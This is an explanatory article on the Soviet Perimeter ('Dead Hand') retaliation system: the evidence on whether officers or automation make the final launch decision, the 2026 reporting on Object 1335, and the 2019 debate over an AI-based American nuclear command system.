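# The Soviet Perimeter ("Dead Hand") system and proposals for automated nuclear retaliation

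## The problem of retaliating after the leadership is dead

Perimeter is a Soviet command system, still in Russian service, that broadcasts a nuclear launch order from rockets in flight after an attack has destroyed the other links between the leadership and the missiles. People also use its popular name, the Dead Hand, loosely for any arrangement that retaliates after the leaders are dead. Most of the evidence suggests that officers in a bunker would make the final decision, though popular accounts often describe a machine that launches by itself. The subject returned to public debate in 2019, when the American defence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated system of its own, based on artificial intelligence. Critics replied that such a system could start a war by mistake.

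A state that relies on retaliation to deter attack wants its enemy to believe that enough weapons will survive any attack to destroy the attacker. But surviving weapons are useless without a launch order. Someone with authority has to live long enough to give it, and it has to reach the missiles across a country under nuclear attack. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because of this weakness. A decapitation strike aims to kill the leaders and cut their communications before they can order retaliation. It needs far fewer warheads than an attack on the missiles themselves, because the Soviet Union had 1,398 missile silos in 1979 but only one capital. An attacker who expects the strike to work has little to fear from the missiles it leaves intact. A country that fears such a strike therefore has a reason to fire early in a crisis, while it still can.

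Bruce Blair (2014), an American specialist in nuclear command, judged that during the Cold War neither superpower had solved the problem of how to retaliate after its leaders were dead. He drew on declassified American studies, which found that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the political and military leadership of the United States and destroy its means of sending launch orders. He wrote that both governments kept this weakness a closely guarded secret.

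### Flight times and accuracy

The Carnegie Endowment (2015) estimated that strategic missiles take 15 to 30 minutes to arrive, with land-based missiles taking closer to 30. Pavel Podvig, who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, found in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006) that American submarines could fire from waters close to Russia, with a flight time of about 15 minutes or less. Russia kept no submarines near the American coast, so its submarine missiles would take about 25 minutes.

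The gap in usable warning was wider still, because planners usually want two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before they trust an alarm. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars pick up the missile later in flight. In most of Podvig's scenarios, the United States would have both signals 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might detect nothing until about 20 minutes before impact, and might not have confirmation from a second sensor until 15 to 17 minutes before, or even 10. In the time left, officers have to check the alarm, reach the leaders, brief them and send out their orders.

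Accuracy decides what a missile from a nearby submarine can destroy. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a 2001 book on the Soviet arsenal that Podvig edited, includes a rule of thumb for the distance at which a warhead destroys its target:

R = k × q^(1/3)

Here R is the radius in kilometres, q is the yield in megatons, and k depends on the strength of the target. The value of k is 4 for city buildings and 0.4 for a silo hardened to 100 atmospheres of blast pressure. A 100-kiloton warhead therefore wrecks city buildings almost 1.9 kilometres away, but has to land within about 190 metres of a hardened silo or an equally hardened bunker to destroy it. Doubling the radius takes eight times the yield, so improving guidance helps much more than increasing yield.

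Early submarine missiles could devastate Moscow, but they were too inaccurate to reliably destroy the bunkers beneath it. The Trident II, which the United States developed during its 1980s build-up, had a short flight time and was accurate enough to hit hardened targets. Soviet leaders also feared the Pershing II, a shorter-range, land-based missile that NATO planned to deploy in western Europe. They "had nearly panicked" over its flight time, according to the Star Tribune's *'Dead Hand' puts chilling touch on arms race* (2009), a review of David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*.

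### Why the Soviet Union planned to fire late

A government in this position can launch on warning or retaliate after ride-out. Launching on warning means firing when radars and satellites indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The leaders are still alive to give the order, and the missiles leave before the attack can destroy them, but a false alarm can start a war. Retaliating after ride-out means absorbing the attack and striking back with whatever is left. A false alarm then does much less harm because nobody fires until bombs have fallen, but enough missiles, commanders and radio links have to survive the attack.

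According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the Soviet Union chose to ride out a nuclear attack before retaliating. For most of the 1960s, its planners had given the question little attention, assuming that a crisis would give them time to raise the readiness of their forces and that many missiles would either survive or be launched first. Rival missile design bureaus then fell into a dispute over what to build next, which insiders called the "small civil war". A high-level commission recommended what it called a deep second strike, with missiles in hardened silos. Planners also considered launch on warning at that point but rejected it.

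One reason was geographic: the Soviet Union had no radars stationed far forward, so its operators would see incoming missiles late. Satellites would detect the missiles only about a minute before the radars did, according to Leonid Ryabikhin's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019). (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications: the sensors, people, procedures and links used to order the use of nuclear weapons.) The operators also knew that their warning equipment was unreliable.

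Soviet planners could accept late warning because they expected enough of their missiles to survive. In the 1970s American missiles lacked the accuracy for a disarming strike. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) estimates from Soviet archives that about 300 land-based missiles would have survived an American first strike in 1979, more than 200 of them with multiple warheads. The figure fell later as the United States deployed more accurate missiles, but the Soviet military planned to hit a fairly small set of targets, so it could tolerate heavy losses. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

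Some insiders remembered the policy differently. Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a missile research institute, said in a 1993 interview that the basic Soviet posture was pre-emption, or hitting an enemy who is about to strike. He said knowledgeable leaders did not believe that Soviet missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively. His interview is in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull's *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), a study for the Pentagon. Burr and Savranskaya write in their introduction to that study, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), that pre-emption remained an option until Leonid Brezhnev renounced it in 1980, and that defence leaders came to emphasise launch on warning more.

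Podvig's version has better support because it fits Soviet spending on hardened silos, mobile missiles, and guidance systems that would still work after a nuclear attack on the silo. Gennady Khromov, an official of the Soviet Military Industrial Commission, also supported it. The 2001 book had described launch on warning as a main Soviet option, and Khromov corrected this in handwritten notes on his copy. Podvig later published the notes on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019). Khromov wrote that the order to retaliate could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on the attacked country's territory. Surikov's doubts may still have been widespread. A leadership that planned to ride out an attack, and suspected that its communications would fail, had good reason to build a system like Perimeter.

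In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began to add a middle option, launch under attack. The order would still come only after the first explosions, but missiles would launch while other warheads were in flight. They would therefore have to leave silos whose neighbours had just been hit. Engineers hardened the R-36M2 missile from its electronics to its body, and its black coating apparently helped it fly through a mushroom cloud. According to Khromov, the programme cost as much as the hardened silos of the early 1970s.

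Russia's present policy is less clear. In its 2020 doctrine, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on "receipt of reliable data" that ballistic missiles were attacking it or its allies. In 2024 it extended the clause to a massive launch or take-off of "air and space attack means". Read literally, both versions permit launch on warning. Podvig accepts that, but points out that a public statement may serve to keep an attacker guessing and need not describe the preferred plan. Russian radars are no further from their targets than before, and he expects the basic procedure to be the Soviet one, though he has admitted that outsiders "don't really know".

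### The normal chain of command

Podvig reconstructs the Soviet procedure for a suspected surprise attack roughly as follows.

1. Satellites or radars detect launches, and the early-warning centre raises an alarm. The alarm carries a grade, such as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch".
2. Officers at the central command post of the General Staff, the top military headquarters, check the alarm. Lower command centres may evaluate it first, though the gravest alarms may go up the chain automatically.
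3. The duty officer sets up a conference call on a secure network named Kavkaz. Analysts believe that it has to include the president (the General Secretary in Soviet times), the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff.
4. If these leaders agree, they send the preliminary command from their "nuclear briefcases", portable terminals called Cheget. Ryabikhin reports that the code has to come from at least two of the three terminals.
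5. The General Staff waits for proof of the attack, which would normally mean detecting nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
6. The leaders issue the launch order, or decide against it.

The unusual part is the preliminary command, which connects equipment that in peacetime is physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. Because the command launches nothing and a mistake is still reversible, leaders can give it on evidence that would be far too weak for a launch, or even before any alarm if a crisis looks bad enough. This takes much of the pressure off the first 15 minutes, when leaders have to decide only whether to make a launch possible. They can wait for the explosions before deciding whether to fire, and even then they could hold back. Khromov told Podvig that Soviet leaders might have treated a single missile, or even a single nuclear detonation, as a probable accident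 and not retaliated.

The designers also worried about unauthorised launches. They aimed to make one about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

### Where the chain breaks

Waiting for explosions protects against false alarms, but the first explosions may kill the leaders who must order retaliation, since Moscow would be among the first targets of any decapitation strike. If the leaders die after sending the preliminary command but before giving the launch order, the missiles are ready but no leader is left to order a launch. The centralised structure that kept Soviet officers from starting a war on their own would then also keep them from retaliating. If the leaders die before sending the preliminary command, retaliation is even harder, since Podvig knows of no way to launch without it.

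So the Soviet Union needed somebody else who could give the order, and a way to deliver it. It relied on reserve command posts to give the order, and these receive conditional authority along with the preliminary command. The 2001 chapter lists the conditions: the supreme commander has authorised this kind of retaliation in advance, the equipment confirms that communication with him is lost, and detectors of seismic shock and other effects have registered nuclear explosions on national territory. The central dispute about the Dead Hand is how much judgement the officers at such a post would then exercise.

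The posts have to survive the attack. Some are airborne, and the 2001 chapter also describes posts on trains that could deploy in a crisis. The best-known is deep inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals, where construction began in 1982. Podvig writes in *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) that the post can withstand a direct nuclear strike and that Russia recently completed a significant upgrade there.

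The designers built multiple channels for delivering the launch order, on the principle that an attacker would not find all of them. Perimeter is one such channel. Its command missiles carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the order in flight, directly to the silos, so the order no longer depends on cables, relay stations or intermediate headquarters. The United States had a similar system, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, until 1991. The American remedy for the loss of the leaders themselves was simpler. According to Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s senior American commanders had advance authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear detonations on American soil.

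### How outsiders know

Blair's New York Times article of 8 October 1993 disclosed the Soviet system to the general public. He based it on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and with American officials who confirmed key details. Valery Yarynich, a veteran of the Soviet missile forces, described the command procedures from the inside in *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* (2003). Dill (2015) recounts in *C3* that researchers later digitised the book from a copy Blair had lent them. The main written evidence comes from Vitaly Katayev, a former missile designer who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee from 1974. He left official documents and notes that now fill ten boxes at the Hoover Institution in California. Hoffman, a Washington Post journalist, combined papers and interviews in *The Dead Hand* (2009). In slides for a talk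 at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011), he put Katayev's collection at more than 10,000 pages. Hoffman drew Podvig's attention to the archive, and Podvig has since done the most sustained research on it.

These people read and helped one another, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The 2001 chapter takes much of its account of the command system from an earlier book by Blair, and Podvig's later work relies on Yarynich and on conversations with Khromov. Katayev's papers are strong on missile numbers and silo strength but much thinner on who may give which order, and the record on that question rests largely on interviews and memoirs. Hines and colleagues warned that many of their Soviet subjects were uneasy with tape recorders, and that some of the records are summaries the interviewer wrote from memory. Their witnesses also disagreed on the basic question of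 whether the Soviet Union had deployed an automatic trigger for the command missiles. Some said it had, and others said it had abandoned the idea as too dangerous.

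## How Perimeter works and whether people make the final decision

Most of Perimeter runs automatically once someone has activated it. Command missiles launch on a radio signal, and missiles in silos launch when they receive the command missiles' broadcasts, without waiting for a crew. The dispute is over whether officers in a bunker decide to launch the command missiles once the conditions for retaliation are met, or a circuit launches them automatically.

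### From the leaders' command to the launch

The leaders first switch the system on, which in Podvig's account means sending the preliminary command. Blair described what seems to be the same step in more technical detail. The General Staff sends a radio station near Moscow part of the unlock codes, which it otherwise withholds so that lower commanders cannot launch missiles on their own authority. In 1993 Blair thought the station was most likely a bunker at Chekhov, 40 miles south of the city. With that part of the codes, the station can issue a valid launch order without further help from above. Blair and Podvig disagree about much of what follows, but in both accounts the system can do nothing until someone at the top has acted.

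The officers at the reserve command post then wait for the other two conditions, lost communications and nuclear explosions. Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that the officers had a checklist of all three conditions. Podvig, citing Yarynich's book, writes that the post must have lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff's central command post, so losing contact with the Kremlin alone would not be enough.

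The types of sensor are less certain. Surikov, the missile expert who told Hines that the Soviet posture was pre-emptive, listed seismic, light and radiation sensors. The summary by Burr and Savranskaya adds a sensor for atmospheric density, which would detect a blast wave. But both lists describe the trigger for a fully automatic version, and it is only an assumption that officers in the bunker would read the same instruments.

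Once the checklist is complete, the officers may order retaliation. Hoffman writes that three or four of them are stationed in a concrete globe deep under a small town outside Moscow. This description probably comes from Yarynich, who visited the spherical bunkers in the early 1980s, according to a Hoffman article that West Hawaii Today (2012) carried after Yarynich's death. More sources support the conditions for launch than the size of the crew or the shape of the room.

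The account of the next steps comes mainly from Blair's interviews. A buried low-frequency antenna sends the order to command missiles up to 600 miles away. The command missiles record the order, take off and transmit it for about 30 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. Blair and Podvig agree that surviving missiles in silos then launch without their crews. Blair added that missiles on trucks would also fire by themselves. Podvig recently wrote that later versions of Perimeter also send the order to mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers, but he mentions automatic launch only for the silos.

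### The 1984 test and the command missiles

On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair's sources later told him that the General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, had activated the radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. The command missile was a converted SS-20, a mobile missile the Soviet Union called the Pioneer. It flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile, which left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

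The test is good evidence that a command missile can launch another missile far away. It shows little about who would decide in a war, because the General Staff started the exercise and Blair describes a small team at the radio station. Blair also doesn't explain the 40-minute gap, which is longer than the flight time he gives for a command missile.

Yarynich had joined the project that year. In November 1983 he had spent ten days in a waterlogged tunnel inside Kosvinsky Kamen, where crews were blasting out the command post then code-named Grot, and had proved that a radio signal could pass through the rock to the outside. His next assignment was to perfect Perimeter, which Hoffman describes as troubled and partially automatic.

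Perimeter entered service in January 1985, according to *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026). Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled Russian businessman, founded the Dossier Center, an investigative group that has studied the system. He writes that the first command missile was a converted silo-based intercontinental missile, followed by two mobile ones, Gorn, built from the Pioneer, and Sirena, built from the later Topol. Russia planned to receive a successor, Sirena-M, built from the current Yars missile, by 2025. This history fits Blair's 1993 list, which puts command missiles in SS-17 silos and on mobile launchers for the SS-25, NATO's name for the Topol. Perimeter has to survive a first strike, and mobile launchers are harder to target than silos.

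### What the witnesses said about automation

Blair's article did much to create the popular picture of Perimeter as a doomsday machine. He wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads "automatically" if an attack killed the top commanders. Later in the article, he added that a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else ran by itself, but he did not say whether the team could refuse.

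In a later piece, Blair still described command missiles that could launch almost the whole Russian force without human intervention. When a reader quoted this in a discussion of a 2006 post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig replied that Blair was confusing separate issues. Missiles can leave their silos without a crew, but this has little to do with an automatic decision to retaliate. Yarynich, Blair's source for key details, seems to have agreed. Khodorkovsky reports that Yarynich later clarified that people in a protected command post would make the final decision.

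The interviews for the Pentagon study contradict one another more directly. Katayev and Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired colonel general, said the Soviet Union had deployed an automatic trigger, to be switched on only in a crisis. Another colonel general, Andrian Danilevich, said the military had explored such systems, found them "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them.

Surikov gave the most specific account in a September 1993 conversation, which Hines and colleagues recorded from notes. He said that he and his subordinates had designed the trigger, whose sensors would launch the command missiles if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. The director of his institute and Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary responsible for military industry, approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it, and the trigger "was never realized". Hines inferred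 that Akhromeev rejected it after becoming Chief of the General Staff in September 1984.

Surikov added that Akhromeev had rejected the automatic trigger on the advice of Korobushin, the same officer who told Hines that it existed. Surikov and Korobushin may have meant different things. Korobushin could have called Perimeter automatic even with officers still in the bunker, because leaders switch it on in a crisis and it then monitors explosions and communications.

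Another possible explanation is that Katayev knew about the approval but had not heard of the military's refusal. According to Arms Control Wonk (2009), he was a senior adviser to the Central Committee's secretary for the defence industry, whose office Surikov said had approved the design. Surikov is the more convincing witness on this point, because a designer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own work.

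Planners considered another automatic design, based on a countdown. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) recounts it from Podvig's 2001 book. After the leaders had activated Perimeter, its command missiles would launch unless an order to stop arrived within a set period. Surikov's trigger needed evidence of nuclear explosions, but the countdown did not, so a broken link that blocked the stop order could be enough to start a war. Planners dropped the idea because they might be unable to stop the process. In the version they deployed, the command missiles launch only when a person at the central command post or a reserve post gives the order.

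Hoffman gives a similar account. Soviet planners drew up a version with no men in the bunker, which he says was the real "Dead Hand", but decided against it because they thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers. According to a Kirkus review of his book, some of them had wanted this version because they worried that human operators might have pangs of conscience.

### The Belyakov memorandum

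All of this testimony dates from after the Cold War. The best contemporary evidence is an internal Central Committee document of 1985, which Podvig published in 2006. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the committee's Military Industry Department, complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top command would activate in a crisis. He considered the proposal extremely important, both militarily and politically.

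Perimeter went on combat duty in the same year. Belyakov was well placed to know what the defence industry had built, and he is unlikely to have asked for a fully automatic system if the military already had one. The document therefore supports Danilevich and Surikov against Katayev and Korobushin. It also shows that a senior figure still advocated automatic retaliation in 1985, but not what the Soviet Union or Russia did afterwards.

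Podvig has changed his description of Perimeter. In 2006 he wrote that the Soviet Union never built the automatic machine and that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". In 2026 he wrote that the capability to work in automatic mode had existed in the 1980s, though the Soviet Union did not use it. If that capability existed, leaders could have removed the officers' decision by choosing a setting, without developing new equipment. Podvig cites no document for the capability and seems to infer it from the procedure. Once the leaders have sent the preliminary command, instruments can measure all the remaining conditions, so a circuit could check them as well as an officer could.

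### Why secrecy weakened the deterrent

Belyakov's proposal added in parentheses that the Soviet Union should notify the adversary when it activated the system. A retaliatory system deters an attack only if the attacker knows about it. Suppose American planners believed that killing the Soviet leaders would leave a 10 percent chance of retaliation, but Perimeter had actually raised it to 90 percent. If they didn't know about Perimeter, they would still base their decision on the 10 percent. The system would then not prevent the attack, but would make its consequences much worse for both countries.

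The Soviet Union nevertheless kept Perimeter secret, and the system became known only after the Soviet collapse. Yarynich told Hoffman that this secrecy was "utter stupidity". Podvig and Hoffman both point to Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine and fails to announce it in time. By contrast, when President Jimmy Carter signed a directive in 1980, PD-59, that made the Soviet leadership a target, Pentagon officials deliberately leaked this part so that Moscow would know, according to Hoffman. Soviet leaders therefore learned of the threat, but the Americans were unaware of Perimeter, the Soviet answer to it.

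Hoffman says he has no proof of why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, but he suspects its leaders feared the United States would target the system if it learned of it. A government can reasonably hide the locations of bunkers and radio stations for this reason, but it can still announce that the system exists.

Podvig doubts that an announcement would have worked anyway. When the Soviet Union pledged in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, the United States was sceptical, and it might have been just as sceptical about a retaliatory system. If people make the final decision, an attacker may also gamble that a few officers in a bunker will not retaliate. An automatic system removes that gamble if the attacker believes in it, which may be why Belyakov wanted both automation and notification.

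### Object 1335 and the 2026 investigation

Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) revived the argument about automation in September 2026. Danwatch, a Danish investigative outlet, had worked with The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center on Object 1335, the formal name of the command post under Kosvinsky Kamen. During 2024 its journalists copied more than two million military procurement documents from a public Russian database. The authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access, but the journalists got around the restrictions using computer scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

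The documents cover thousands of orders for the site. Between 2018 and 2024 the military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers (about 20,000 tonnes, according to The Insider), enough cement for a high-rise of 30 to 40 storeys and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. The Insider reports that purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021. In 2020 alone contractors used 5,429 light fittings and 160 ventilation units. At least 24 underground chambers appear in the documents, and the main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart. The military also bought earthquake-resistant air conditioning and filters against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination.

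These purchases are strong evidence that Russia has greatly expanded a bunker meant to keep working during a nuclear war. They don't show whether a person gives the launch order, so the investigators turned to articles by Russian officers. The most important are by Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. Khalin wrote in 2022 that work was under way at Object 1335 to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty. A Colonel Y. Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on full combat duty in 2023. According to Khalin, the upgraded system can work "both in automated and in automatic mode", and in 2026 he again wrote that an automatic retaliatory strike was technically possible.

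In automated mode, an officer at the protected post makes the final decision. In automatic mode, which the leaders must first select, the system launches when its conditions are met, without any further human decision. Khodorkovsky presents this as a result of the modernisation.

Podvig argues that Russia cannot have reactivated the Dead Hand because it was never switched off, and he also disputes that the automatic mode is new. The Dossier Center had found a photograph of a poster on the history of the military unit that runs Object 1335, and the poster lists construction as continuing to the present day. Danwatch wrote that analysts had believed for decades that the site was dormant, but not all of them did. The Blair piece that Podvig's reader had quoted by 2006 credited Kosvinsky with restoring Russia's confidence in its ability to retaliate after the radio stations near Moscow had become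 vulnerable.

Podvig also objects to using these names for the whole system, since Perimeter is strictly one of its communication channels and Object 1335 is one of its reserve posts. Upgrading the bunker can make the system harder to destroy without changing the rules for using it, and Podvig sees no sign that the rules have changed.

Khalin's statement deserves to be taken seriously, since few people who have written publicly about the system know it so well. But he was describing his own work in a newspaper for missile veterans, and Russia has something to gain if foreign governments believe him. He was also writing about what the equipment can do, not whether Russian leaders would ever select automatic mode. Podvig has found no evidence that Soviet leaders ever selected it.

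Podvig also thinks that the choice of mode makes little difference at the reserve post. If the plan is to launch whenever a set of conditions holds, he sees little difference between an operator turning the key after seeing a red light and the signal going straight to the circuit. Whether there is a difference depends on whether the operator is free to refuse. Hoffman's description of the officers as a "human firewall" assumes that they are. Podvig wrote in 2025 that the extent of their autonomy is unknown, though he expected that somebody in the Soviet chain of command would still have had to assess the whole situation before ordering a launch.

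## The 2019 proposal for an American automated system

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed an automated American system in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, published on 16 August 2019 on War on the Rocks, a website for national security specialists. They were concerned that a president might not have enough time to respond to an attack, whereas Soviet engineers had designed Perimeter in case the country's leaders were already dead. Both men had helped design Air Force courses on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the Air Force's Air University reprinted the article on its site.

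### Attack-time compression

Lowther and McGiffin used the term attack-time compression for the shrinking time leaders have to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct their forces. In the 1950s Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, and missiles cut that to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin feared that hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly under power at about five times the speed of sound, would cut it again. They quoted Rich Moore, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, who said there might be only six minutes between launch and impact.

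Lowther and McGiffin also listed hypersonic glide vehicles and stealthy cruise missiles. A glide vehicle launches on an intercontinental missile, then manoeuvres through the atmosphere at close to 20 times the speed of sound. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take roundabout routes to avoid radar. They acknowledged that hypersonic cruise missiles were still in development, but Russia already had stealthy ones.

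Moore gave six minutes as a flight time, but Lowther and McGiffin later use it as the most a president might have to make a decision. Within those six minutes, officers would also have to detect the launch, check it, reach the president and send out the orders. At five times the speed of sound, or about 1.5 kilometres a second at high altitude, a missile covers roughly 540 kilometres in six minutes, so it would have to be launched fairly close to its target. An ordinary subsonic cruise missile needs about half an hour to cover that distance, and it shortens the warning only if radars fail to detect it.

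Lowther and McGiffin argue that the existing NC3 system may be too slow. American planners distinguish a "thick line", the full set of peacetime communications, from a "thin line", the reduced set meant to survive an attack. An enemy could first use cruise missiles to knock out important parts of both. The modernisation programme was replacing old components with newer versions, and they doubt this would speed up the whole sequence enough.

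Finally, Lowther and McGiffin argue that deterrence holds as long as Russia and China think they cannot destroy the United States by surprise, prevent its retaliation or break its control over its forces. If either country comes to think that a president could not respond in time, it may take greater risks. This argument only requires someone in Moscow or Beijing to think a surprise attack would succeed, whether or not it is likely to. Lowther and McGiffin say they believe this calculation is already changing, but they offer no evidence of what Russian or Chinese leaders think.

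### The four options

Before they reach artificial intelligence, Lowther and McGiffin consider three other ways out.

The United States could build forces better able to absorb a first strike, for example by putting its land-based missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos. It would then ride out an attack before retaliating, the policy that Podvig attributes to the Soviet Union. "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" argues that many Americans would die in the first strike, the leadership might die with them, and the attack would damage the forces and communications needed for a response. This option would also radically change a modernisation plan that was already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

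A second possibility is pre-emption. The United States would spend more on intelligence about an enemy's preparations, and the president would be free to strike first once an attack looked imminent. Lowther and McGiffin call this contrary to American values, though they think it might be more acceptable than the destruction of American society.

Lowther and McGiffin write that the United States could also put its adversaries under the same time pressure by placing nuclear cruise missiles or intermediate-range missiles near their borders and coasts. They hope that mutual danger would bring everyone to the negotiating table, as they believe it did before the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. They accept that fear of a surprise attack can be destabilising. If one nuclear power refused to negotiate (they suggest China), the result would be a race for the ability to strike first.

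The proposal's fourth option is a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system based on artificial intelligence. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The system would then analyse sensor data, determine whether an attack was under way, select the matching response from the approved list and send the orders. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, later described this as changing the order from detect, decide, direct to decide, detect, direct. The new order saves time because the president deliberates before the crisis.

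Lowther and McGiffin point to a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as a model for the analysis. It aimed to interpret events from their context and timing. They see learning as the biggest difficulty, because a program can become a champion at the board game Go through repeated play, but nobody can practise nuclear war that way. They therefore expect a narrow system that does limited analysis and picks among planned options to be easier to build than a general one that learns.

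The article is ambiguous about the machine's role. In one passage, the machine detects the attack, chooses the response and directs it. In another, artificial intelligence is best suited to "assist humans" with detection and the choice of a plan, and may ease the time problem only "to a small degree". An assistant would leave the decision with the president, but Lowther and McGiffin themselves write that six minutes would remain a fundamental problem. The full system would remove the delay by taking the president out of the decision at the moment of the attack.

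### How it would differ from Perimeter

Lowther and McGiffin proposed a system that "would determine the response based on its own assessment of the inbound threat". They wrote that this would make it much more than a "dead man" switch. Despite their article's title, they did not propose a copy of the Soviet system.

The proposed American system differs from Perimeter in three important ways. Perimeter's reserve post has to wait for nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with the leaders, whereas the American system would respond to missiles still in flight, when the president might be alive and reachable. *Strangelove redux* (Field 2019), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* two weeks after the proposal, pointed out that the system would not necessarily wait for a nuclear detonation. In the terms used for Soviet planning, Perimeter supports retaliation after ride-out,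 while the full version of the American system would automate launch on warning. The American system would also choose among several responses, whereas Perimeter passes on an order to launch. Finally, most of the evidence puts officers at the last step of the Soviet system, but Lowther and McGiffin mention nobody in that position.

Their history of Perimeter is also doubtful on one point. They write that once the United States knew of the system, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. But in 1980, before Perimeter existed, a deliberate Pentagon leak had sent the opposite message.

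The text is more cautious than its title. Lowther and McGiffin write that the United States "may need" such a system, that artificial intelligence "is no panacea" and its failures are "numerous", and that readers should take seriously the experts who fear that designers cannot control what they build. They mainly wanted to persuade readers that the current modernisation plan did not deal with the loss of time to respond. In the conclusion, they say that whether the country chooses artificial intelligence, one of the other options or something else is not their primary concern.

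### O'Brien's reply

Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, rejected that premise in *Whither Skynet?*, published on the same website on 11 September 2019. He went through the new Russian weapons one at a time and asked whether each would leave a president with less time.

He argued that the Avangard glide vehicle flies more slowly over a long route than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives more warning. Its manoeuvres make the target hard to predict, but the president would probably know how many were coming, and bombers would have longer to leave their airfields. This is a good answer on flight time but a less complete one on warning, because a low-flying vehicle stays below the horizon of ground radars for longer. Satellites would still detect the heat of the launch, but confirmation from a second kind of sensor could come late.

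Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with intercontinental range, can attack ports and coastal cities. It cannot reach Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of the American strategic forces, and O'Brien thought it unlikely to get far enough up the Chesapeake Bay to threaten leaders in Washington. It could destroy a submarine base, but some missile submarines are always at sea. The Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, could approach from directions that American radars cover poorly. O'Brien doubted it would work well, since the United States had abandoned a similar weapon, and he thought it no harder to detect than other cruise missiles.

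O'Brien took the danger from cruise missiles launched by submarines near the coast more seriously, but denied that it was new. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union could have used dozens of attack submarines against Washington in this way. The United States responded by preparing several fixed and mobile sites for its leaders, and later put interceptors around the capital. He also pointed out that Vladimir Putin had openly described the new weapons as a way to get through American missile defences. On that reading, Russia built them to protect its own ability to retaliate, so they are weak evidence that it was preparing a surprise attack.

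O'Brien wanted artificial intelligence to help analysts, and his example came from the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the Aleksandrovsk, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after American commanders had planned to bomb and invade the island. Software that connected such evidence quickly could have warned the commanders that the island might hold nuclear warheads. But O'Brien opposed letting a machine command nuclear forces, partly because it might have to work from false or missing data.

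For the problem of keeping command alive, he suggested cheaper remedies:

- More mobile command posts and duplicate communications.
- Restoring mid-air refuelling to the next Air Force One, so that the president could stay aloft longer and decide from a fairly safe place.
- A "letter of last resort" aboard each missile submarine. Britain uses this method: the prime minister writes sealed instructions, which the submarine's commander opens if the government appears to be gone.

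The letters are a Dead Hand in the loose sense that they allow retaliation after the leaders have died. But a person carries them out, and they require no rapid judgement about an incoming attack.

### What is left of the time argument

O'Brien's argument is strongest for the long-range weapons and weakest for missiles fired from close to the coast. The close-range threat is old, so Russia has not suddenly changed the balance, but the United States may never have solved the problem. Blair judged that it had not done so during the Cold War. Faster missiles also reduce warning time. If sensors detect both at launch, a hypersonic missile fired from 540 kilometres away gives six minutes of warning, compared with half an hour for a subsonic one. How often the United States would face this threat depends on where Russian submarines patrol. When Podvig studied the question in 2006, Russia kept none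 near the American coast.

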